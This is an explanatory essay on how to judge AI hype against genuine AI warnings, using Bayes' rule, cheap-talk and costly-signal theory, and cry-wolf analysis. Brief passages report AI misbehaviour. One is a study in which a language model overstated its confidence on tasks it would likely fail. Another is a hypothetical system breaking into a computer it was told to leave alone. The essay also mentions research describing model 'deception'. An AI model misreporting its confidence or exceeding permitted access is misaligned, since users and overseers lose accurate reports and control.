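# AI hype and the credibility of AI warnings

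## What counts as an AI warning signal, and what counts as hype?

AI hype means describing artificial intelligence (AI) in stronger terms than the evidence supports. AI warnings are statements that the technology has become dangerous or soon will. The same people and companies often issue both, sometimes in the same announcement.

People have used ambitious terms to attract money for AI since the field was named. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth, according to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026). In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised up to $40 billion for the stated purpose of research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do any intellectual task a human can. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*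 (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes this as the largest single round a private technology startup had ever raised.

The people best placed to know whether a new system is dangerous often work for a company that gains when outsiders think the system is powerful. Listeners may miss a real change if they discount everything these people say, or reorganise their work around a change that never comes if they believe all of it.

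A *warning signal* is an observation or statement that should raise a listener's estimate that AI has become, or will soon become, dangerous or much more capable. Tone doesn't matter, so a dull line in a test log can be a strong signal, and a loud warning isn't one unless it gives a careful listener reason to raise that estimate. A *capability jump* is a gain in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicted, so nobody can establish a jump without a trend to compare it with. A model that beats its predecessor by the usual margin is not a jump, even if the company calls it one. AI can also become dangerous without a jump, because steady progress can eventually produce a system that does serious harm.

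### Four kinds of statement

People use "AI warning" for at least four different things, which need different kinds of checking:

- A milestone announcement has the form "our model can do X". It usually comes from a company at a launch, sometimes from researchers: in 2023 Bubeck and colleagues wrote that "sparks" of AGI were already visible. The claim is about the present, so anyone with access to the model can test it, provided that X is specific enough.
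- A danger warning has the form "X is dangerous". Company heads issue these, and so do current and former employees, academics and campaign groups. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. That May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the US Senate about the dangers of AGI. Such claims are hard to check because they concern what would happen if someone misused a system or lost control of it.
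- A forecast has the form "X will come by 2028". Company founders make forecasts, as do people who forecast for a living. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% back in 2011.
- An incident is something that happened: say, a system deleted a customer's records, or broke into a computer that its operators had told it to leave alone. The company, the victim or an outside investigator may report it. The argument is then about the cause, and about whether it could happen again on a larger scale.

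A single speaker can combine several of these. In January 2025 Altman asserted that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would soon join the workforce. The first statement is a claim about know-how that outsiders had no way to test, and the second is a forecast. If agents arrive later than he predicted, listeners have reason to trust his timelines less, but they have learnt little about whether an incident report from engineers at the same company is accurate.

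Independent evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, can help assess milestone announcements and some danger warnings. An *independent check* is a test of a claim by people who choose their own method and are not controlled by the claimant. An outside tester who runs tasks that the company picked has not made an independent check.

The audiences for these claims differ as much as the speakers. Members of the public mostly decide whom to trust and what to ask of politicians. Officials decide whether and when to regulate. Practitioners, who build AI or use it at work, can check a claim against what they have seen the system do. Safety strategists decide how the charities, institutes and research groups that try to reduce AI risk use their staff and money. Predicted dates matter most to the strategists, because they would need a very different plan if AGI were two years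 away rather than twenty.

### When a claim outruns its evidence

An *overclaim* is a statement about an AI system that is stronger than the evidence for it at the time. Whether the statement later turns out to be true doesn't affect whether it was an overclaim. *Hype* is a sustained pattern of overclaims that raises expectations, regardless of who makes them or whether they are sincere.

Some writers draw the line elsewhere. Belsunces Gonçalves treats hype as something people deliberately mobilise for economic, cultural and political ends. Intemann (2020) defines hype as exaggerating the positive aspects of science, openly or by implication, in ways that undermine the goals of science communication in a particular context. Under this definition, calling something hype is partly a value judgement, because it depends on what the audience needs the information for. Read strictly, the definition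 would exclude exaggerated dangers. But a warning that a model could shut down a power grid also implies that the model is very capable. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel uses the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and spreads them by presenting them as dangers.

The case for leaving sincerity out of the definition rests largely on how AI researchers use words. LaCroix and colleagues coin "glosslighting" for using a term that has a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one, such as "agent", "hallucination", "reasoning" or "alignment", so that the audience hears the everyday meaning but the speaker can fall back on the technical one if challenged. One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In their paper on the method, Wei and colleagues left open whether the network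 is "actually 'reasoning'", yet the title says the method "Elicits Reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues do not require anyone to have meant to mislead. It is enough that the effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward the wording. Plenty of honest technical writing would count as glosslighting by this standard, but the standard explains how a field could produce hype even if few people in it lie.

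The same ambiguity appears in warnings. LaCroix and colleagues cite a study by Ji-An and colleagues that uses words such as "deception" for model behaviour, with a footnote disclaiming any human-like meaning. A newspaper reader who learns that a model "deceived" its testers may picture a scheming mind. A sceptic who rightly doubts the scheming mind may then dismiss the measured behaviour too.

A statement can be hyped and still contain a true warning. Suppose a company says its new model can break into any computer network in the world. Outside testers try it on 100 test networks with known weaknesses. It gets into 30 of them; the previous model got into 2, and the one before that into 1. The company's claim is grossly overstated, but the rise from 2 to 30 is a capability jump, and whoever runs a hospital's computers should act on it this month. Disputes over actual warnings, including Anthropic's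 in 2026 about its model Claude Mythos Preview, are partly about how much of the announcement was hype and how much was a true warning.

### The hype cycle

The best-known picture of hype is the *hype cycle*, a chart introduced in 1995 by Gartner, a consultancy that sells technology research to businesses. Its curve rises steeply, falls, then climbs slowly and levels off. Gartner plots expectations on the vertical axis against the innovation's proven value over time on the horizontal axis.

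Gartner divides the curve into five phases. An "innovation trigger", such as an early demonstration, brings publicity, often before any usable product exists. At the "peak of inflated expectations", some success stories circulate, often alongside many failures. In the "trough of disillusionment", experiments fail to deliver, interest wanes and some producers go out of business. On the "slope of enlightenment", the surviving firms release second- and third-generation products and more businesses see what the technology is good for. Mainstream adoption takes off on the "plateau of productivity". The full cycle often takes three to five years.

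Gartner (2003) printed two pieces of advice on its hype cycle chart: don't join in just because it's "in", and don't miss out just because it's "out". The chart has fared worse as a description of how technologies develop. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, a 2016 review by the investor Michael Mullany, judged that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". The Economist's *Free exchange* column later extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies pass from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many spread without these swings, and about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found "incongruences". They suggest keeping the notions of peak, disappointment and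 recovery, though not necessarily the model itself.

Gartner concedes that some innovations "fall off along the way". If The Economist's estimate is anywhere near right, "some" understates how many. But disappointment doesn't always finish a technology, since by the same estimate about four in ten of the disappointing ones come back. These figures are rough and depend partly on where Gartner's analysts chose to place each technology. Gartner also has a commercial interest in hype. It reserves its hype cycle research for paying clients, an example of what *After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) describes as hype becoming a business in its own right.

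Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, shows how little we can conclude from a technology's position on the hype curve. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* places it in the trough that follows the peak. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a study that found growing momentum, with venture investment still rising, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Perhaps both are right about different things. Gartner (2026) reports that businesses now worry less about what models can do than about reliability and return on investment. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027, citing cost, unclear value and weak risk controls.

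The vertical axis of the Gartner hype cycle shows what people expect from a technology, not how capable or dangerous it is. Business customers' expectations can fall in the same month that a model gains a harmful capability. Knowing that AI is "in the trough" may be useful to someone buying software, but it is not evidence that a warning about danger is false.

### Deep hype

The Gartner curve includes a trough, when customers find out that a technology falls short of its promises. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about AGI avoid this trough. Ordinary hype gathers around a product or a breakthrough, gives people the impression that they have little time to act, and usually passes quickly. *Deep hype* is long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation. Its promises are "nearly impossible to verify in the present" because they depend on so many open questions and concern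 such an undefined future. Money and attention can therefore keep flowing even though the promises haven't been tested.

Four of the open questions concern AGI itself. It has no agreed definition, though OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly settled on a financial one of at least $100 billion in profits. Its uses are vague, so promoters can present it as both a cure for disease and a threat to human existence. Its business case is unclear, and its predicted arrival dates keep shifting. In September 2024 Altman spoke of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A month later Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said that AGI could come as early as 2026, or much later. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, said that it would begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves adds uncertainties about the consequences for government, the economy, international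 relations, ethics and human survival.

The dates are a partial answer to the argument because people can check them. Two thousand days from September 2024 run out in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. But the wording makes the predictions much harder to test. Nothing that happens in 2026 could disprove Amodei's version, and no single outcome could disprove Legg's even odds. So Belsunces Gonçalves seems right about most promises of AGI as their makers phrase them. The argument doesn't apply to the narrower claims made along the way. For example, testers can already establish whether a model can find a particular class of software flaw.

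A promise that nobody can yet check may still be true. Belsunces Gonçalves starts from the position that AGI is neither clearly defined nor technically feasible, but a reader who thinks it may be feasible will interpret some of the same evidence differently. In 2020 an OpenAI paper suggested that larger models perform better, and ChatGPT's success then reinforced the claim. Belsunces Gonçalves sees this as real progress lending credibility to a fiction, while someone who takes the warnings seriously would call it a prediction that came true. The lack of a due date does not favour sceptics, since "this will never work" has no due date either.

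### Two ways of being wrong

A listener who cannot wait for certainty has to treat a claim as true or not, and may be wrong in either direction.

| | Listeners believe the claim | Listeners do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | They prepare in time | They ignore a real jump or danger |
| The claim is false | They change strategy for nothing | They carry on, and lose little |

The two harmful cells are the top right and the bottom left. Ignoring a real jump leads to a *miss*, an event that happens without a warning or after a warning that people ignored. Believing a false claim can lead to a needless *pivot*, a large change in strategy, such as moving staff, money or policy goals to a plan that assumes advanced AI will come soon. Gartner warns against the same two errors in its two mottos, but a firm that misses a good software tool can usually buy it later.

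How sure a listener should be before acting depends on how bad each kind of error would be, so two people who agree on the probability that a claim is true can still disagree about whether to act. Let C be the loss from acting on a false claim and L the loss from ignoring a true one, and assume for simplicity that correct responses carry no loss. Acting then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability that the claim is true exceeds C/(C + L). If ignoring a true claim would be nine times as bad as acting on a false one, that threshold is one in ten. If the two errors would be equally bad, it is one in two.

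Every warning in the bottom row is a *false alarm*, meaning that the event it warned of did not happen. A warning that leads people to prevent the event also counts as a false alarm, even though it was well worth giving. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms, so seven false alarms in ten warnings give a ratio of 0.7. A speaker can lower this ratio by warning less often, but that leads to more misses. False alarms may also do harm later, which the table leaves out because it treats each claim on its own. The *cry-wolf effect* occurs when earlier false alarms make people respond less to warnings. When this happens, a false claim today makes a later miss more likely.

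The debate over AI warnings is largely about whether believing false warnings or dismissing true ones is now the greater risk. Sceptics argue that AI companies and those who echo them have overclaimed so often, and gain so much from being believed, that people should set their warnings aside until an independent check confirms them, and should not shift their priorities towards AGI, which may be far off. Others argue that AI is advancing fast enough for some of the warnings to be true whatever the motives behind them, so people who have learnt to dismiss them all as hype will miss an important jump in capability.

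## How much should a listener discount a warning from an interested speaker who has been wrong before?

An AI company gains customers, investment and political attention when outsiders believe its latest model is powerful, so it has a reason to announce a capability jump even when there hasn't been one. That motive doesn't make any particular announcement false, and a listener needs to know how much more likely the company is to announce a jump when one has happened than when it hasn't. Even a company with a strong motive to exaggerate may be less likely to announce a jump that hasn't happened, if only because customers will soon be able to check the claim by using the model.

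Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the general point in *On Bounded Distrust* that people can learn a lot from a source they don't trust to tell the truth, as long as they know its incentives and the consequences it would face for lying. He also calls this a difficult skill.

Phillip Stocken, an accounting researcher, studies the forecasts that managers issue about their own firms. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, he thinks managers are as likely to manipulate bad-news forecasts as good-news ones, and he advises investors to look for the incentives behind both. Some listeners trust bad news because they assume nobody would invent a story that hurts them, but by Stocken's reasoning, a company's warning that its own product is dangerous doesn't become credible just because it sounds damaging.

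### Bayes' rule for announcements

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's new model is a real capability jump. She estimates that the company would announce a jump 90% of the time if it had one and 30% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so an announcement triples her odds from 1:9 to 3:9, raising her probability from 10% to 25%.

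The company's history of overclaiming affects the 30% figure. The more often it has announced jumps that weren't there, the higher that figure should be and the less its next announcement is worth:

| How often the company announces a jump when there is none | Likelihood ratio | Belief after an announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |

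In the bottom row, the company announces a jump equally often whether or not it has one, so the announcement carries no information and the listener's estimate stays at 10%. That estimate came from other evidence, such as the trend in test results, and the company's bad record is no reason to lower it. An announcement would be a reason to lower it only if the company announced jumps more often when it had none than when it had one.

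Silence is also evidence. If a company announces 90% of its real jumps and 30% of its non-jumps, then when it says nothing, the likelihood ratio is 10/70, and a listener's belief that a real jump has occurred falls from 10% to under 2%. In this example, silence is considerably more informative than an announcement.

Suppose outside testers then run an independent check that detects a real jump 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. After a positive result, the listener who had reached 25% goes up to 84%, while someone who had ignored the announcement and stayed at 10% reaches only 64%. If both need to be 70% sure before acting, only the first will act.

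If a check comes back negative, the first listener's estimate falls from 25% to about 7% and the second's from 10% to about 2%. Listening to the company therefore does the first listener little harm, as long as she acts as a 25% probability warrants and the check happens soon.

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is only valid if the check can go wrong independently of the announcement. If the company chose the test tasks, the same flattering tasks may have produced both the announcement and the "confirmation", and the listener would have heard roughly the same evidence twice. The percentages are also uncertain. Few outsiders know how often a company announces jumps that it doesn't have, and two people with different estimates will reasonably reach different conclusions from one press release. A blanket rule of discounting company claims, such as the one the computer scientist Cal Newport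 recommends, amounts to assuming that the announcement's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis. In its model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by behaving differently, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth falls in.

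Suppose a model's true capability is anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants to estimate it correctly, but the company wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too high. If the company could name any number and be believed, it would always add 10. The public would learn to subtract 10, the company would then add 20, and so on until exact numbers were useless.

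Two vague messages can still be credible, though. Suppose the company says "modest" for anything below 30 and "major" for anything above. The public estimates 15, the middle of the lower interval, when it hears "modest", and 65 when it hears "major". If the model is really at 20, the company would like the public to believe 30. An estimate of 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so the company truthfully says "modest". The boundary falls at 30 because a company with a model at exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which message it sends.

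The more the company wants to exaggerate, the lower the boundary falls and the more cases "major" covers. When the company wants to exaggerate by 25 points, the boundary reaches zero and it says "major" whatever the truth is, so nobody learns anything. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that, under some further assumptions, communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

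How much the public can learn from an AI company's unverifiable statements therefore depends partly on whether there is a limit to how powerful the company wants to seem. If there is no limit, the public can learn nothing from its cheap talk. Most companies probably do have a limit, because customers who expect too much will cancel their subscriptions and officials who are frightened enough may restrict the product. This limit might be much higher during a fundraising round. The model also suggests that listeners shouldn't be impressed by precision they can't check, since "forty per cent better at reasoning" may contain no more information than "better".

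Not all company statements are cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper by the economist Navin Kartik, contrasts the Crawford and Sobel approach with an older one by Grossman and Milgrom, in which listeners can verify information, so the speaker can withhold it but cannot lie. Under those conditions a refusal to disclose is suspicious, since a company with a good result would want to show it. Kartik studies the case in between, where a speaker can lie but faces consequences for it, and AI companies are often in this position. An executive who lies about a model may anger investors or be contradicted by former staff, but perhaps not for a year or two. If a company publishes its test tasks and lets outsiders run them, its claim is no longer cheap talk, because outsiders can check it.

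### A speaker with a reputation to spend

Listeners usually have to judge a speaker's honesty from how earlier statements turned out. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person benefits from giving accurate and valuable information for a while, because this builds a reputation, but may later benefit from exploiting that reputation with a lie. A good record is therefore evidence of honesty, but a dishonest speaker would also want one. Listeners should be most careful when being believed once would be worth more to the speaker than being trusted afterwards. For an AI company, that might be just before a large share sale or a vote on regulation.

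Even honest insiders make mistakes, so a single false statement doesn't expose a liar, as it would if the speaker always knew the truth. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to cover such mistakes, with a focus on financial insiders and "gurus" whose announcements can move prices. Because private information is noisy, the public can't cleanly separate lies from errors, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

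To illustrate the difficulty, suppose an honest insider's announcements prove right 80% of the time and an opportunist's 50% of the time, and a listener starts out thinking the speaker is equally likely to be either. One wrong announcement lowers her belief that the speaker is honest from 50% to 29%. But two right announcements and one wrong one, in any order, leave her at 51%, so an opportunist can exaggerate once without losing credibility if the other two announcements prove right.

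Benabou and Laroque conclude that it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders where people cannot easily check whether they are telling the truth. This would make lying less profitable instead of relying on listeners to detect it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to have people who own no part of the company that built a model decide whether it is dangerous.

In *The Confidence Game* (2026), Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti apply similar reasoning to AI systems themselves. In their two-period game, an AI agent tells a user how confident it is about each task and earns a fee whenever the user hands one over. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user assumed that the agent was honest, she would blame every failure on bad luck, so the agent could overstate its confidence without damaging its reputation. When they put a language model in the agent's role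 and told it its true chance of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail.

They also calculated that this exaggeration destroyed 68% of the gains from delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the reports no longer contained, which even a user who understood the agent's strategy could not recover. These percentages depend on the payoffs in the game and wouldn't carry over to press releases, but the mechanism might. If a company calls every release a breakthrough, listeners can correct for its average exaggeration, but they can't tell from the announcements which releases really were breakthroughs.

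In the same model, the user learns how good the agent is only when she gives it a task, so someone who rejects every claim without testing any will never see the evidence that would change her mind.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A *costly signal* is an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe what it implies. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI in a policy brief. Its definition is a little different: a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they fail to follow through. It describes four kinds:

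- "Tying hands" means making a public commitment, for example to test every model, so that breaking it would be embarrassing.
- Sunk costs are part of the price from the start. A company might build large testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a company agrees to continuing verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may offset them over time. Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret is one example.

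Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. That cost it the chance to be first.

A listener can weigh a costly signal, such as a delayed release, by its likelihood ratio, just as with a statement. Suppose a company would delay a release 40% of the time if it thought its model was dangerous and 5% of the time if it didn't. A delay then has a likelihood ratio of 8, compared with 3 for the announcement in the earlier example, and would raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the company thinks its model is dangerous from 10% to 47%.

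The 5% is hard to estimate. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it is to signal good conduct without practicing it, and how the signal's meaning changes with context and over time as incentives distort it. A company short of computing power might have to limit a launch anyway and could call this caution. If journalists and regulators start rewarding delays, more companies will delay for the reward, and listeners will learn less from each delay.

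A costly signal is evidence of what the speaker believes, which isn't the same as evidence that the belief is correct. A company might give up a lot of revenue because it has misread its own tests. The 47% above is the listener's probability that the company is worried, and her probability that the model is dangerous should usually be lower.

### Why good warnings are mostly false alarms

A listener may need to act on a warning even when she thinks it is probably wrong. Weather forecasters use a variant of the threshold C/(C + L) called the *cost-loss rule*. L is still the loss from ignoring a true warning, but C is now the cost of protection, which people pay whether or not the disaster comes, so protection is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is greater than C/L.

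Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers run up the hill, each loses an hour's work worth $10, for a total cost of $60. A wolf would eat about three sheep worth $200 each, for a loss of $600. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 0.1, so the boy should call out whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. As many as 90% of his warnings could then be false alarms, even if he judged the chance of a wolf correctly every time. The villagers in the fable gave up at a false-alarm ratio of around 67%. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

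The share of false alarms wouldn't always be as high as 90%. If the boy's estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, he would give many of his warnings on strong evidence, and a 10% threshold would produce only 45% false alarms. But strong evidence of rare disasters seldom turns up, so most warnings about them rest on estimates only slightly above the threshold, and most are false alarms.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argues that if losing a flock to a wolf is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, it is worth responding to up to ninety-nine false alarms to prevent one attack. She points out that the boy who cried wolf in the fable was lying, whereas people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who openly worries about something that turns out fine. She thinks this makes people who see real risks from AI afraid to mention them, because they assume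 they will get only one chance and must save it for a danger no one can deny.

Official warning systems operate with many false alarms. *False alarms and close calls* reports that the false-alarm ratio for US tornado warnings was 0.76 in 2003, and that the National Weather Service aimed to lower it to 0.70 by 2010. The paper disputes how the service counts false alarms. Some of those in the official statistics may have been close calls, and the ratio alone doesn't show how skilled the forecasters are.

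The shepherd and his neighbours may have different C/Ls. He might lose a hundred times what a false alarm costs him, while a neighbour with fewer sheep loses only ten times as much. It is then reasonable for the shepherd to raise a twentieth false alarm, but unreasonable for the neighbour to answer it. With AI companies, there is also the difference that somebody else usually pays for the response to their warnings. Even an honest company might warn more often than its listeners would like.

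Roulston and Smith also ask what a forecaster should do if the audience is intolerant of false alarms. They assume that fewer people comply as the forecaster lowers the warning threshold. In the simplest version, the share who comply equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at a 30% probability persuades 30% of the audience. If protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be hard to justify from the ratio of protection cost to loss alone.

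This seems to support the advice that AI warners should save their credibility, though the benefit depends heavily on the circumstances. With a C/L of 0.01, a moderately intolerant audience and plenty of high-probability forecasts, raising the threshold to about 30% cuts the expected cost by more than half. When confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant, raising the threshold cuts it by less than 5%, because the forecaster hardly ever has a warning strong enough for anyone to heed. AI catastrophe looks more like the second situation. The calculations assume a pattern of compliance rather than measuring it, and Roulston and Smith say that researchers understand the real pattern poorly.

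Punishing false alarms can also have benefits. *Cry‐wolf syndrome in recommendation* (Li, Li and Liang, 2023) models a manufacturer who relies on a forecaster and becomes less willing to follow advice after a recommendation turns out badly. If the forecaster's ability is fixed, this only hurts the manufacturer. If the forecaster can improve, the threat of being ignored may push them to invest in accuracy.

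The cost-loss rule assumes that the listener must decide today. Waiting can be cheaper if a better forecast is due soon and protection won't cost much more by then. This matters when deciding when to pivot.

### What a run of failed warnings proves

How much a speaker's failed warnings should count against them depends on the probabilities they gave. Suppose someone issues ten separate warnings, each of a 5% chance of disaster, and nothing happens. If all ten estimates were right, the chance of this was 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it was the most likely outcome. Suppose someone else issues three separate warnings, each of a 90% chance of disaster, and again nothing happens. If those estimates were right, the chance of this was 0.1³, or 0.1%.

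A listener can compare a speaker who warns of disaster with a rival who says there was never any danger, giving the two equal credence at first. If the speaker gives a 5% chance of disaster on ten occasions and none happens, belief in the speaker's estimates falls from 50% to about 37%. After three failed warnings that gave a 90% chance, it falls to 0.1%. If the 5% estimates were right, it would take 59 consecutive warnings before the chance of seeing no disaster fell below 5%.

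A sceptic who has been right to dismiss ten AI warnings in a row may have good reasons, or may be dismissing every warning without checking, and the record alone barely distinguishes the two. Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong*, a reply to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a security guard at a pillow shop who sometimes hears a noise and checks whether it is robbers. It is always the wind. If robbers come once every decade or two, a guard who stops checking will be right nearly every night but will miss the robbers when they come.

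These figures assume that the warnings were independent, but often they aren't. If three 90% forecasts all rested on one assumption about how fast AI would improve, the chance of all three failing could be as high as 10%, because a single mistake could make them all wrong. A chief executive who repeats the same failed date in three interviews has made one bad forecast. For the same reason, a run of failed 5% warnings with a shared cause is even weaker evidence against the speaker than the 60% figure implies.

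In a parable popular among people who worry about catastrophic risks, a boy cries "there's a 5% chance there's a wolf!" The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day some of them stay at home. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. By then they had seen two warnings fail, which was about 90% likely even if the boy's estimates were right, so they had learnt almost nothing about him. The story favours the boy by bringing the wolf on the third day, since accurate 5% warnings would be followed by a wolf only one time in twenty on average. But the villagers would have needed a much longer record to tell whether he had estimated 5% carefully or said it whenever he heard a noise.

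### Alexander's drug example

Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* is about warnings that fail several times even though the danger is real. In his example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor says 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against going above 100 mg. The patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, and is fine both times. By now he thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" shouldn't count as a failed prediction.

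According to Alexander, critics of a Californian AI safety bill argued that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then 10²⁴, and were now worrying about 10²⁵. Since the smaller models had turned out safe, the critics saw no reason to listen this time. Alexander replies that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. The argument is therefore about when AI becomes dangerous, and it makes sense to keep checking.

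Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug in the example is harmless at any dose. Otherwise it becomes harmful at some unknown dose, equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000 mg. The chance that harm begins in the first 250 mg is half of a quarter, or 12.5%. If the patient takes 250 mg without harm, the chance that the drug is harmless rises from 50% to 57% (0.5 divided by 0.875). But the risk of the next 250 mg also rises, from 12.5% to 14.3% (0.125 divided by 0.875), because the harmful dose, if there is one, must now lie in a smaller range.

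Now change one assumption. Suppose that if the drug is harmful at all, each increase of 250 mg has the same 25% chance of hurting the patient, however much he has already taken safely. The initial risk is still 12.5%, but now it falls:

| Highest safe dose so far | Risk of the next 250 mg if harm starts at an unknown dose up to 1,000 mg | Risk of the next 250 mg if every increase is equally risky |
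|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 250 mg | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| 500 mg | 16.7% | 9.0% |
| 750 mg | 20.0% | 7.4% |

Alexander's argument holds under his assumption that the danger grows with the dose and must appear eventually if the drug is harmful. Without that assumption, the patient is right to relax a little after each dose. Alexander recognises this limit and gives the example of "Penny Panic", who says before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. Nothing makes this more likely with each election, so she should lose credibility each time they win and it doesn't happen. She should lose it slowly if she gave a 2% chance each time and quickly if she gave 98%.

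More capable AI systems can do more harm if someone misuses them, so AI seems closer to the drug than to Penny's elections. But the drug example has a known upper limit of 1,000 mg, and nobody knows the equivalent for AI. If AI passes the level at which most people expected trouble and nothing happens, the danger point may be much further away than anyone thought, and the risk of the next step could fall. The steps may also differ in size, since a company can double its marketing budget for a release that is hardly more capable than the last one.

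The calculation also gives sceptics some support. Belief that the drug is harmless reaches 80% after 750 mg, and someone who thinks the current kind of AI will never become very dangerous can likewise count each safe release as evidence for that view, though one safe release doesn't show that the next will be safe. A rise from 12.5% to 14.3% isn't a reason for much more alarm. It justifies checking again, and whether it justifies anything more expensive depends on C/L.

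Alexander admits to making this mistake himself. In 2024 he dismissed claims that President Biden had dementia, partly because similar claims in 2020 and 2022 had seemed wrong. He now thinks he should have started from the chance that a man of Biden's age develops dementia, which he puts at about 4% a year, or about 8% over the two years he hadn't been paying attention. That chance didn't depend on who was making the claims or why.

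### Can anyone prove a warner wrong?

If a failed warning hardly counts against the person who gave it, a warner could be wrong for decades without losing credibility. Alexander worries that people now use "it hasn't happened yet" to argue against all caution, but they could also justify any precaution by saying "it could still happen."

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a recent book that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that this theory can't be falsified, and say they expected a book full of evidence but didn't find one. Other critics complain that such theories rarely predict anything new that should happen before the disaster, so ordinary events can't count against them. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company and mention that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.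 They too are interested speakers, but their objection doesn't depend on their motives.

Listeners should be most suspicious of an untestable warning when the speaker is very confident of it. Someone who says that AI will probably kill everyone at some unspecified time, but can't name any earlier event that would change their mind, is asking for a lot of trust.

Warners can best respond by giving probabilities and dates. "This model might be dangerous" can never be proved wrong. Neither can a single warning that "there is a 5% chance that criminals will use this model to shut down a hospital by the end of next year", but a hundred separate warnings of this kind can be tested together. If the estimates are right, about five of the events should happen, and the chance that none does is only 0.6%. Grace similarly recommends collecting and scoring the predictions of a person or movement, instead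 of denouncing every warning that doesn't come true.

Weather forecasting has shown that attaching numbers and dates to predictions can expose exaggeration. The Weather Channel tended to overstate low chances of rain, so that a 5% chance might be reported as 20%. People could detect this by comparing its forecasts with how often it rained, which they could not have done if the channel had said only "it might rain".

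A speaker's track record would be harder to judge for AI warnings, because one person may make only ten serious predictions in a career, too few to show whether a 5% estimate should have been 1%. Nobody can have a track record on predicting human extinction, so people who warn of it have to be judged on their predictions about earlier developments, such as which abilities models will gain and what kinds of accident will come first. Audiences may also hear "5%" as "it will happen" or as "don't worry", a problem that *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* studied by comparing stated probabilities with flat recommendations.

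Another reason Roulston and Smith favour stating probabilities is that a forecaster who simply says "act" has guessed at everyone's costs and losses, and at how many false alarms they will tolerate. If the forecaster says "5%" instead, the people who know these things can decide for themselves. A hospital that should act at 2% and a software buyer who should act at 50% can then use the same warning, and only the hospital needs to act.

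## Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

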